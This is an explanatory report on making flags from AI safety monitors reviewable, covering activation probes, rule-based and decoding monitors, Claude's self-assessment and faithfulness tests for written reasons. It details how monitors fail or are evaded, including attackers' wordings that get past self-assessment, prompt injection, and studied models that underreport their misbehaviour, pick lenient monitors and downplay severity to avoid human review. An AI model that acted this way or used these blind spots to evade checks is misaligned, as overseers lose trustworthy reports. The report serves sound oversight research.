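For every token, the monitored model computes an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe has a list of weights of the same length, which it learned from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the activation by the matching weight and adds up the products. If **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the activation at token *t* and **w** is the list of weights, the token's score is

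*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = **w** · **h**<sub>*t*</sub>

A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one score for the whole text. The simplest rule is to average them. Suppose four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.8, and each token contributes a quarter of its own score:

| Token | Score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
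| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total | | 0.8 |

The third token supplies three-quarters of the score. The split is exact and, unlike Shapley values, requires no sampling or choice of baseline. Many probes then convert the total to a number between 0 and 1 (0.8 becomes 0.69), and the contributions add up to the total only before that conversion.

### Why the highlighted token may not be the cause

Splitting the probe's score by token shows where in the text the score is high, but not which words made it high, because each activation also contains information from earlier tokens. Suppose a user writes, "Write a script that gets into this mail server without the owner noticing. Thanks!" The highest token score could fall on "Thanks", because by then the model has processed the whole request. Highlighting "Thanks" would accurately show where the score peaked, but it wouldn't help a reviewer understand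 the flag.

Models seem to store information at punctuation marks and filler tokens. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) cites earlier research in which models summarised the sentiment of a passage at its punctuation marks. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traced how changes to a model's activations affected its later reasoning, and found that question and filler tokens had higher attribution than the meaningful words in the response. Both findings are reasons to expect that a safety probe will sometimes highlight the wrong word, though neither measures how often this happens.

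To find out whether a word caused the flag, someone has to delete the word and run the model again. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using a probe for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and wondered if that was wrong. When the word "emergency" was removed, the probe no longer flagged the message, and a reviewer who saw that result could quickly dismiss the flag.

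A company could use the split that needs no extra compute to pick a few suspicious passages, then rerun the model, removing one passage at a time. This takes far less compute than SHAP but has the same weakness as occlusion. If the user mentions the stolen mailboxes twice, deleting one mention may change nothing.

### Averages, maximums and attention

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly on long texts. Suppose 50 tokens of a 10,000-token conversation describe an attack and score 4 each, while all the others score −1. The average is −0.975, compared with −1 for a conversation with no attack. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports this weakness in probes for biological-weapons requests. The averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested.

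Taking the maximum token score avoids the dilution. The four-token example would score 2.4, all from the third token, so that is the only token to highlight. But a single odd word can then raise a flag. McKenzie and colleagues found maximum pooling less reliable than averaging or attention in their tests, probably because judging the stakes often requires reading the whole conversation.

As a compromise, Cunningham, Peng and their co-authors used a running value, which is half the current token's score plus half the previous running value. The highest running value becomes the final score. For the four scores above, the running values are 0.05, 0.125, 1.26 and 0.88, so the final score is 1.26, nearly all of it from the third token. Their version first converts each token's score to a number between 0 and 1, a step this example skips. The rule favours short passages over single words, which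 also suits a reviewer who needs somewhere to start reading.

An attention probe learns a second list of weights, which set how much each token counts. If the four tokens count for 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%, their contributions are 0.01, 0.02, 0.24 and 0.35. The fourth token now contributes most, although the third scores almost five times as high. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes, described in the first section, extend this design to handle long conversations.

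Highlighting tokens by their scores alone can mislead reviewers. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, "jammer" scored highest for stakes, but the probe gave most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. A reviewer checking that decision would need to see both the scores and the weights.

### Ways to show a reviewer more than a number

Companies have several ways to make a probe's flag easier to review. No published study seems to have tested any of them on people who triage these flags, so the last column lists the closest evidence.

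| Method | What the reviewer sees | Closest test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Token highlighting | Passages where the score was high | Highlights from text classifiers |
| Similar labelled cases | Past cases and their verdicts | Interviews with security staff |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Named concepts active in the text | Five PhD students exploring a classifier |
| Readable rules | The rule and the words that met it | None |
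| Decoded activations | A description in ordinary language | Researchers' own audits of models |
| Second model reading the text | A written reason | Ratings of explanations |

The software could show the reviewer past conversations whose activations were close to those of the flagged one. A reviewer can judge these without knowing anything about activations, and learning that 16 of the 20 nearest were authorised security tests would help them assess the flag. However, closeness in activations may mostly reflect topic, so a request to attack a mail server could bring up twenty harmless questions about configuring one. Matching on the probe's score instead is also unreliable, because two conversations can both score 0.8 and have nothing else in common.

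The source of the labels also matters. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on conversations that GPT-4o wrote and labelled, so neighbours from that set would show a reviewer what GPT-4o considers high-stakes. Conversations that reviewers had already investigated would be better evidence.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to name what an activation contains. It is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, each activation had 768 numbers, the autoencoder had 6,144 features, and 8 could be active per token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature in that paper responded to sports statistics.

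A probe can take these features as input instead of raw activations. Each feature then contributes its value times its weight to the probe's score, so the score can be broken down by concept. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing found that such probes beat ordinary ones at tasks including detecting harassment and violence. The probes worked best with about 1,000 features, chosen from roughly half a million, so a reviewer could see only the top few.

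Kerrigan and colleagues asked five PhD students who knew about sparse autoencoders to spend 30 minutes using their tool to explore a classifier of news articles. The students generally liked the tool but often asked for the full article instead of a snippet. Without it, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier or the original label was wrong. When a user pasted a snippet into the tool's test box, its features could behave differently than in the full article, because words outside the snippet had influenced them. Some features had no clear meaning. Since specialists had these difficulties with news, a reviewer with five minutes per flag will probably do no better with a list of features from a conversation about malware.

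### Flags from readable rules

GAVEL, a monitor released in January 2026, starts from concepts that people have chosen. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, defined 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, or discussing payment tools. They trained a small network to detect each element from a model's activations, token by token. Rules then combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not". The phishing rule, for example, is

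create content AND (tell the user to click or enter OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information)

When a rule fires, the reviewer can see the rule and the tokens that triggered each element. A company can also change a rule without retraining the detector, so it could correct a rule the same day a reviewer complains about it.

Reviewers can spot a bad rule more easily when they can read it. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which also describes a student's essay on voting reform. In the experiments, a rule could draw on the whole conversation, so its elements might come from unrelated messages. A reviewer who sees the rule can notice both problems immediately, which is an advantage over seeing only a score such as 0.93.

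However, GAVEL's readable explanation stops at the elements. If it detects "making a threat" in a harmless sentence, the reviewer has only a neural network's unexplained output, though this is a smaller claim to check than the whole flag.

GAVEL almost perfectly separated harmful from harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 had written for nine kinds of misuse, with false-positive rates between 0 and 2%. On ordinary conversations from two public datasets, the rates were 8.8% and 0.8%, which would mean 8.8 million or 800,000 false flags per 100 million harmless conversations. When GPT-4 was told what to look for, it did as well as GAVEL on unaltered conversations but much worse on those altered to evade monitoring. GAVEL's advantage is therefore greatest on conversations that a human reviewer may also struggle to judge from the text.

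### Decoding activations into words

Other researchers train language models, called activation oracles, to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as whether the assistant has a hidden goal. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these oracles can recover secrets that researchers trained into models. On one test, the best oracles were right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On another, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 4%. This is progress, but a reviewer couldn't rely on explanations that are right only 21% of the time.

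A natural language autoencoder explains an activation without being asked a question. One model describes the activation in words, and another tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An early version had sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

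The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one autoencoder gave three other names. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the claims of four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of those claims. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could correctly answer 79% to 86% of simple questions about the text. The descriptions tend to get the subject right but the details wrong, which is dangerous in a file about a named customer.

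Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. Software can do a little of this checking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compared decoded claims with separate probes on the same activations. All 27 claims this check marked as suspect were false, but on the control model it caught only 3.7% of the 733 false claims.

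Decoding may also add little when the transcript is available. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the decoding methods tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse-autoencoder features) improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

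The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. They may have helped there because the transcripts left out the answer. If so, decoding is a poor way to explain an ordinary flag and is best used on flags that the text can't explain.

### A second model that reads the text

The most practical option is to send the conversation to a language model and ask it for a reason for the flag. The reviewer can then check that reason against the conversation. But the language model hasn't seen the activations the probe read, so it can give a second opinion on the case but can't explain why the probe fired. The next section covers whether its written reason reflects even its own judgement.

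In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators scored explanations that language models had written for hate-speech flags. Explanations of wrong classifications got lower marks for content but still read fluently, and they tended to include irrelevant or excessive detail. The annotators did not triage flags, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations led to better verdicts.

Probes and language models make different mistakes, so disagreements between them are informative but hard to interpret. If the probe fires and the second model finds nothing, the probe may have fired only because of a word like "emergency", or it may have detected something the second model can't detect. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) shows that the latter happens. Five language models judged whether samples of Python code contained a vulnerability. Their yes-or-no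 answers were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance, while probes on the same models' activations were right 72% to 77% of the time. A company that drops every flag its second model rejects would lose this signal.

### Why an accurate probe can make a useless alarm

If reviewers can't check why a probe fired, they have to rely on its past performance. Developers usually report this as an AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful cases at the threshold it uses. Suppose a tenth of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the rest score below. The AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold that allows false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases is above all the harmful ones, so the probe misses them all.

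In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit from October 2026, Gao tried to predict whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in the documents it read. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But with its threshold set to raise false alarms on at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

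Part of the gap arises because one figure counts attempts and the other counts cases. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty, and an agent that works for hours may be checked hundreds of times. The reviewer's screen should therefore show the false-positive rate per task or per conversation, since the reviewer has to investigate the whole task or conversation.

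A threshold must also be based on enough harmless examples. If a company sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the company needs 59 cases. To be equally confident that it is below 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's strict weapons monitor flags traffic, it would need about 6,000. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, so the method correctly set no threshold.

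A well-supported threshold can still fail when the traffic changes. Gao calibrated two monitors to a 10% false-alarm rate, but their rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20%.

Probes may still be useful despite the audit's results. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, adding activations to a simple text monitor raised the share of cases caught from 38% to 64% at the stricter threshold. The test with the planted instructions covered only one 7-billion-parameter model and had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set. Gao also didn't measure reviewers' time. Still, a reviewer who sees "AUROC 0.92" beside a flag learns almost nothing about whether that flag is correct.

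### When nothing in the text looks wrong

A flag is hardest to review when the probe's score is high but a careful reader finds nothing suspicious in the transcript. The flag may be a false alarm, or it may be correct for one of two different reasons.

In the vulnerability example, the evidence is in the code, but the reader has missed it. Gao gives a general argument that this should often happen. A model computes its activations from the text, so for a fixed model they can't contain any information about the case that the text lacks. They may only make the information in the text easier to find. An expert with enough time could confirm such a flag, starting from the highlighted passage.

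Even a skilled reviewer can't settle a flag by rereading the transcript when the missing information is in the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on false statements that no reader could identify from the transcript. In one test, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagging 3% of the true ones. Across eight test models, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the worst.

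Hollinsworth and colleagues strongly recommend probes for any potentially risky model, because probes come close to the best available monitoring at a fraction of the cost. They also point out that monitors that only read text fail by design in cases like the identical denials. This easily leads to the view that a flag deserves investigation on the probe's record alone. Doctors order a biopsy after an abnormal scan without knowing what caused the shadow, and the earlier rule for when a flag is worth checking doesn't require an explanation either. If companies ignore every flag that lacks visible evidence, they will miss the best-hidden misbehaviour.

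The opposing view is that nobody should act on evidence they can't check. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that safety-critical settings require transparent and auditable definitions of a violation, which they say current activation monitors can't provide. McKenzie and colleagues call it risky to rely on a single probe for critical decisions. The "emergency exit" mistake was easy to correct because the word was visible. A similar mistake in a flag with no visible evidence could go uncorrected indefinitely, and an accused user would have no evidence to dispute.

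Much depends on how good the probe's record is, and for now the sceptics have the stronger case. Suppose 1 denial in 1,000 is false. Among 100,000 denials, a probe with the error rates above would catch 94 of the 100 false ones and wrongly flag 2,997 true ones, a precision of 3%. A flag with that precision could justify an hour of an engineer's time, but not a conclusion about the model. The base rate is also a guess. Hollinsworth and colleagues could score their probes because they had independent evidence of what each model believed, and they acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. In deployment, a reviewer who finds nothing will probably record a false positive, so the probe's measured precision will be too low if some of those flags were correct.

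The two positions are easier to reconcile once we know who or what is under suspicion. When a probe flags a model, engineers can look for evidence that others can check. They can rerun the model on altered versions of the task, inspect what it did to files and accounts, and search its training data, as Anthropic's auditors did with the Russian answers. Decoded activations can suggest where to look, and it does little harm if most suggestions are wrong. Meanwhile, the company can restrict the model's permissions and easily restore them later.

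When a probe flags a user, investigating usually means reading more of that person's conversations, which invades their privacy even if they are innocent. The argument for acting without visible evidence is also weaker, because the accuracy figures for false denials concern what a model believes, and no comparable evidence shows that a probe can detect what a user intends but hasn't written. A high score might justify a closer look at the flagged conversation, but a ban should require evidence that a reviewer can point to.

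## Written reasons from language-model monitors

A prompted language model is the only kind of monitor that can state its evidence in ordinary language. The company describes what to look for and asks for a reason in the same instructions, and the model returns a score with a sentence or a paragraph of explanation. But language models write fluently even when what they write is false, so a well-written reason can still be wrong about the case or about why the monitor raised the flag.

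### Reasoning before the score and justification after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If a monitor writes "8 out of 10" and then a reason, the reason can't have affected the score, and after an 8 it is likely to argue for suspicion. If the monitor writes its reasoning first, the reasoning can affect the score but doesn't have to. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which models' written reasoning left out the factors that drove their answers.

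A monitor can perform somewhat better if it reasons before answering. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) prompted a monitor to estimate how likely a conversation was to have a harmful goal, with and without asking for step-by-step reasoning. When a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, asking for reasoning raised the AUROC only from 0.945 to 0.958. It improved timing more, raising the share of harmful conversations first flagged while the harm was under way from 14% to 26%.

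Whether a monitor writes its reasons before or after scoring also affects how many tokens it writes. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning before scoring each of 100 million conversations, it writes 10 billion tokens. If it instead writes a 100-token justification only for the 1% it flags, it writes 100 million. A cascade keeps some of the benefit of reasoning first while writing fewer tokens, because only the second-stage model has to reason before it scores.

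Whichever order a company chooses, the text under review can influence the monitor's reason. In one case, a model believed its environment was simulated, and this led Anthropic's offline monitor to treat a real attack as permitted.

### Claude's self-assessment

Anthropic's self-assessment, a routine check the company has used since June 2026 and described that October, produces a short written reason. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a brief instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe Claude's answer as having five parts, shown here with invented answers for the mail-server request.

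| Part of the assessment | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Is the request potentially harmful? | Yes |
| Kind of harm | Cyberattack |
| Priority for human review | 6 out of 10 |
| Did Claude refuse? | No |
| One-sentence explanation | The user asked for a script that exploits a known flaw in a mail server and mentioned no permission from its owner. |

If Claude writes the parts in this order, the explanation is a justification after the fact.

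The check takes little computation because Claude has just processed the conversation to answer it, and the servers still hold the intermediate results in memory. Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. An article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate safety models. It puts the output at about ten tokens, which is too short for a sentence, so the figure presumably leaves out the explanation.

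Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessment with a stronger monitor, also a prompted language model. With false positives held to 1%, Claude caught 78% of the cases the stronger monitor had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between the two models, so harm that both miss doesn't lower them. They also don't measure the quality of the written reason that comes with each flag. To find out whether the reasons help reviewers, a company would have to give reviewers the same flags with and without them.

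Claude's training may not have done much to improve its written explanations either. According to 凤凰网, Claude first learned from example assessments by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that had read all the safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it on six points: valid format, the flag itself, the category of harm, the subcategory, whether it had refused, and how close its priority score came to Mythos Preview's. The reward did not cover the explanation, so it did not favor accurate explanations over merely plausible ones, though Claude may still have learned to write good ones by imitating Mythos Preview.

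Self-assessment seems to catch harms that were not in its training data. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from that data, the share of such cases that self-assessment caught hardly fell. A written reason is especially useful for flags like these, because a fixed list of categories may have no good label for a new harm.

Each night, the system groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with repeated high-risk flags to the safety team. One business customer had more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Nobody would read 100,000 one-sentence explanations, so in a case like that a reviewer needs a few of them to see what kind of conduct is involved, and then a reliable summary of all the violations.

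### A model that judges its own conversation

In self-assessment, Claude judges an exchange it has just taken part in. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that this is circular. If a clever prompt has persuaded Claude to help with an attack, the same model has to assess the conversation with that prompt still in its context. A small separate classifier reasons less well, but the attacker hasn't already manipulated it.

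The contrast is a little overstated, because a separate classifier that reads the whole transcript also reads the attacker's prompt. The classifier helps because it's a different model. An attacker who has spent a week tuning a prompt against Claude may not have tuned it against the classifier, and probably can't see the classifier's output.

Defenders of self-assessment can answer that helping with a request and assessing it are different tasks. Claude might write the mail-server script because the request is plausibly legitimate and still report that a person should look at it. Anthropic trained Claude separately to assess requests, and Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside its other monitors rather than replacing them, and O'Shei expects most companies to do the same.

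The overall recall can't settle the dispute, because the objection is about conversations in which the attacker succeeded. If Claude refused in 90% of harmful conversations, and the assessment flagged 84% of those but only 24% of the ones in which Claude helped, overall recall would still be 78%.

One test partly supports the objection. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. This is partly because attackers can learn from a block which wording failed, but they learn nothing from an offline flag. Still, they did find wordings that got past the assessment, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence of innocence when the user is skilled and determined.

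The problem is worse when the model has to report its own misbehaviour. Golchin and Wetter gave four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, a tool for reporting themselves, with fields for a reason, a severity level and an exact quotation as evidence. They then tested the models in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as a maths problem with a planted hint that might sway the answer. GPT-5 classified each session by whether it warranted a report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the warranted cases. When the instructions tied a model's final evaluation to using the tool, the models filed 147 reports for every 100 warranted cases, so many reports were unnecessary. The extra reports concerned low-severity cases, and Golchin and Wetter conclude that the pressure did not improve reporting of more serious misbehaviour.

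These models were not specially trained to report themselves, and such training may help a great deal. Golchin and Wetter cite a study in which training agents to report their own scheming reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did. Claude's self-assessment has also recorded agents taking actions that users had not authorised. But a model that has learned to deceive users in its answers could also lie in its assessment, so a company should have a different model give the reasons about its conduct where it can.

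Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had a milder form of this weakness. Claude reviewed finished runs by Claude models, so it didn't have to judge a conversation it was still part of. But it could have shared the blind spots of the models it reviewed, and a confident written reason for clearing a run would not have revealed them.

### Summaries of summaries

A reason attached to one response can't show harm that appears only across many responses. In October 2024 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic tells the two apart.

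A language model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, although the interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person looks at the account.

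If 200 interactions of 100,000 tokens each are summarized in 300 tokens apiece, the text shrinks from 20 million tokens to 60,000. The reviewer starts with a report on these summaries. The model's instructions describe known harms but also tell it to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. In one case, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered.

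Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using both real traffic and red-teaming. They rated each summary for accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale from "Yes" to "No". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries received one of the top two ratings for accuracy 96% of the time and for completeness 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the summaries are usually accurate and complete, but weaker evidence about rare harm, because a summariser could do worst on harmful interactions and still have a high average. Including red-teaming helps because it puts more harmful cases in the sample.

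The account reports are harder to evaluate because they contain inferences about a pattern. Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable but give no figure. Because reviewers read the interactions only when a report suggested a violation, they would not have caught a report that described a click farm as software testing. To find such mistakes, the company would have to read some interactions from accounts whose reports suggest no violation.

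Combining citations with a random sample of the account's interactions is a good idea. Suppose 5% of the interactions are harmful. Ten chosen at random will include a harmful one only about 40% of the time, so the reviewer needs the citations to find the harm. But the citations alone could make the account look much worse than it is, so the reviewer also needs the random sample to see what the other 95% looks like.

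### What the user asked and what the model did

Monitors often react to a harmful request even when the model refused it. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues took conversations in which an AI agent carries out a harmful task and made 1,644 altered copies. Each copy matches its original up to a chosen message, after which the agent refuses.

The best-performing monitors were instructed to rate the agent's actions, not how harmful the conversation sounded. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations, most of the models tested still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Another monitor, which rated the intent behind the tasks, gave the refusal messages themselves an average suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with every model but the smallest. A single Gemma model wrote all the conversations,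 so the rates could differ for other agents' refusals, but monitors built on several model families showed the same pattern.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, but a company looking for misuse might still want to know about the attempt. Either way, a reviewer has to know whether the agent refused or complied. A refused request for a phishing campaign may call for a warning or a closer watch on the account. If the agent carried out the campaign, someone has to secure the stolen accounts. A reason such as "The user asked the agent to collect passwords and send them to an outside address" is equally accurate in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell from it which one happened.

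Claude's self-assessment includes whether Claude refused, which removes most of this ambiguity in a chat but may be too coarse for an agent. In one of the benchmark's examples, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. If the agent had refused only that last step, "refused: yes" would be true even though the attack on the victims had already succeeded. A better reason lists the harmful actions the agent completed, with the message number of each.

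The written reason should also include the source of the instruction. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the user may be the victim. A reason that describes only the harmful content could lead a reviewer to ban the person whose data the agent just gave away. The monitor that rated the intent behind the tasks was barely better than chance on these attacks, with an AUROC of 0.52. The same monitor reached 0.985 when prompted to rate the agent's actions.

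A monitor that writes its reason as soon as it suspects harm may describe the wrong moment. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the goal. On tasks split into innocent-looking pieces, even the best of the main monitors flagged within that window in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most misses were early flags on preparatory steps. An early warning helps stop an agent, but a reviewer who opens the case later needs a reason written after the conversation ended.

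### Testing whether a reason is faithful

A reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the monitor's output. A company can test this by changing the conversation and seeing whether the score changes, but nobody can establish it just by reading the reason. Suppose a monitor gives the mail-server request 8 out of 10 and cites the phrase "without the owner noticing". The invented scores below show what the test might find for a faithful reason and an unfaithful one.

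| Text given to the monitor | Score if the reason is faithful | Score if it is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 8 | 8 |
| Cited phrase removed | 3 | 8 |
| Another phrase of similar length removed | 8 | 8 |
| Username removed | 8 | 3 |

Removing another phrase is a control, because some monitors may lower their scores for any damaged text. In the last column, the score depends on the username, but nothing in the written reason indicates this. A company can run this test on a sample of flags instead of every one.

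Scores can vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare averages. Pramod and colleagues averaged five runs for most of their monitors. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6. A fall from 8 to 3 would then be clearly more than chance, while a fall from 8 to 7 could easily be chance. As with occlusion, repeated evidence can hide the effect of removing one passage, so the tester has to remove every passage that supports the same point.

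Comparing reasons across repeated runs takes little extra work, since a monitor that averages five scores can also produce five reasons. If the score stays at 8 while the cited evidence changes between runs, that evidence probably doesn't determine the score. Agreement between runs is less informative, because a monitor whose score depends on the username could still cite the same plausible evidence every time.

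Published evidence on stated reasons comes mostly from models explaining their own behaviour. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, models that chose to report to an AI monitor instead of a human one had to say why, and they typically wrote that an AI was more efficient and burdened people less. The tool descriptions mentioned neither point, and Golchin and Wetter call the reasons confabulated. The researchers then offered the models an AI monitor and three human ones, labelled junior, senior and lead. The models mostly chose the AI or the junior person and almost never the lead, which Golchin and Wetter interpret as a preference for the most lenient monitor.

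This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model could have learned that AI review is cheaper without reading it in a tool description, and a model trying to save people's time would also favour junior staff over the lead. A better test would vary leniency and cost separately, for example with a strict AI monitor and a lenient human one. The severity labels are harder to excuse. In one case that GPT-5 rated high severity, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled its own misbehaviour low severity and used that label to argue against involving a person.

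A company can also build a monitor so that part of its reason is faithful by design. In Pramod and colleagues' extract-and-evaluate method, one step quotes passages from the conversation and another scores only those quotations, so nothing outside them can affect the score directly. This monitor was about as accurate as one that read everything and rated the agent's actions. Its AUROC was 0.953 on split tasks and 0.990 on prompt injections, compared with 0.952 and 0.985. However, the username could still influence which passages the first step picks, and the evaluator's explanation of how it weighed the quotations may not be faithful.

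To decide on a flag, a reviewer mainly needs the stated reason to be true. If the monitor reacted to a username but cites a real message offering stolen mailboxes for sale, the reviewer can confirm the message and act on it. Faithfulness, meaning that the stated reason is what actually led to the flag, matters more to the people who maintain the monitor, because reacting to the username will produce bad flags on other accounts. It also matters when a reviewer dismisses a flag because the stated reason is weak, since the monitor may have reacted to stronger evidence that it didn't mention.

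### Three justifications for one harmless question

Suppose a chemistry teacher tells Claude that a cleaner at her school mixed bleach with toilet cleaner last week and had to go to hospital. She asks which gas the mixture produced and why, because she wants to explain it in a lesson on household safety. Claude answers that it was chlorine, explains in a sentence that acid in the toilet cleaner reacts with the bleach, and warns never to mix the two. A monitor for chemical weapons flags the exchange.

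A score alone would read "Chemical weapons: 0.91". The reviewer learns the category and has to open the conversation for everything else.

A fluent reason might read: "The user sought information on generating a toxic gas from common household products, using an educational pretext. The assistant provided the requested chemistry, which could assist a person planning to cause harm." Most of this is defensible, but "pretext" is an accusation without evidence, and the summary leaves out the accident and Claude's warning. The summary also sounds alarming, so a hurried reviewer could escalate the case without noticing that it presents a safety question as a plan to cause harm.

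The last version quotes the evidence, sets it beside the rule and gives the strongest innocent reading. The policy clause here is also invented.

| Part of the justification | Text |
|---|---|
| What the user asked | "Which gas did that produce, and why does the mixture give it off?" (message 1) |
| What Claude did | Named chlorine, explained the reaction in one sentence and warned against mixing the products (message 2). Gave no amounts or method. |
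| Policy clause | "Users may not seek instructions for making or releasing toxic chemicals to harm people." |
| Strongest innocent reading | A teacher wants to explain an accident that has already happened. She doesn't ask how to make more of the gas, collect it or release it. |

The reviewer can see that the question doesn't match the clause and dismiss the flag. The three versions differ in what they let the reviewer check:

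| What the reviewer may want to check | Score alone | Fluent reason | Quotation, clause and innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked | No | In paraphrase | Word for word |
| What Claude did | No | Vaguely | Yes, by opening message 2 |
| Which rule may apply | Category only | No | Yes |
| Whether an innocent reading fits | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the user is a teacher | No | No | No |

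None of them can show whether she is really a teacher, because that requires context from outside the conversation. That hardly matters here, because a poisoner who sent the same message would have learned little more than what is printed on the warning label of a bottle of bleach.

Software can check a quotation by searching for its words in the cited message, and can reject a justification with an invented quotation before a reviewer sees it. The search can't detect a quotation that is accurate but misleading. If the monitor had quoted only "Which gas did that produce", the reviewer might have imagined a different conversation. Message numbers help because they let the reviewer read the surrounding lines. If the company keeps none of the conversation, the reviewer can't do that, and the software has to check the quotation before deleting the text.

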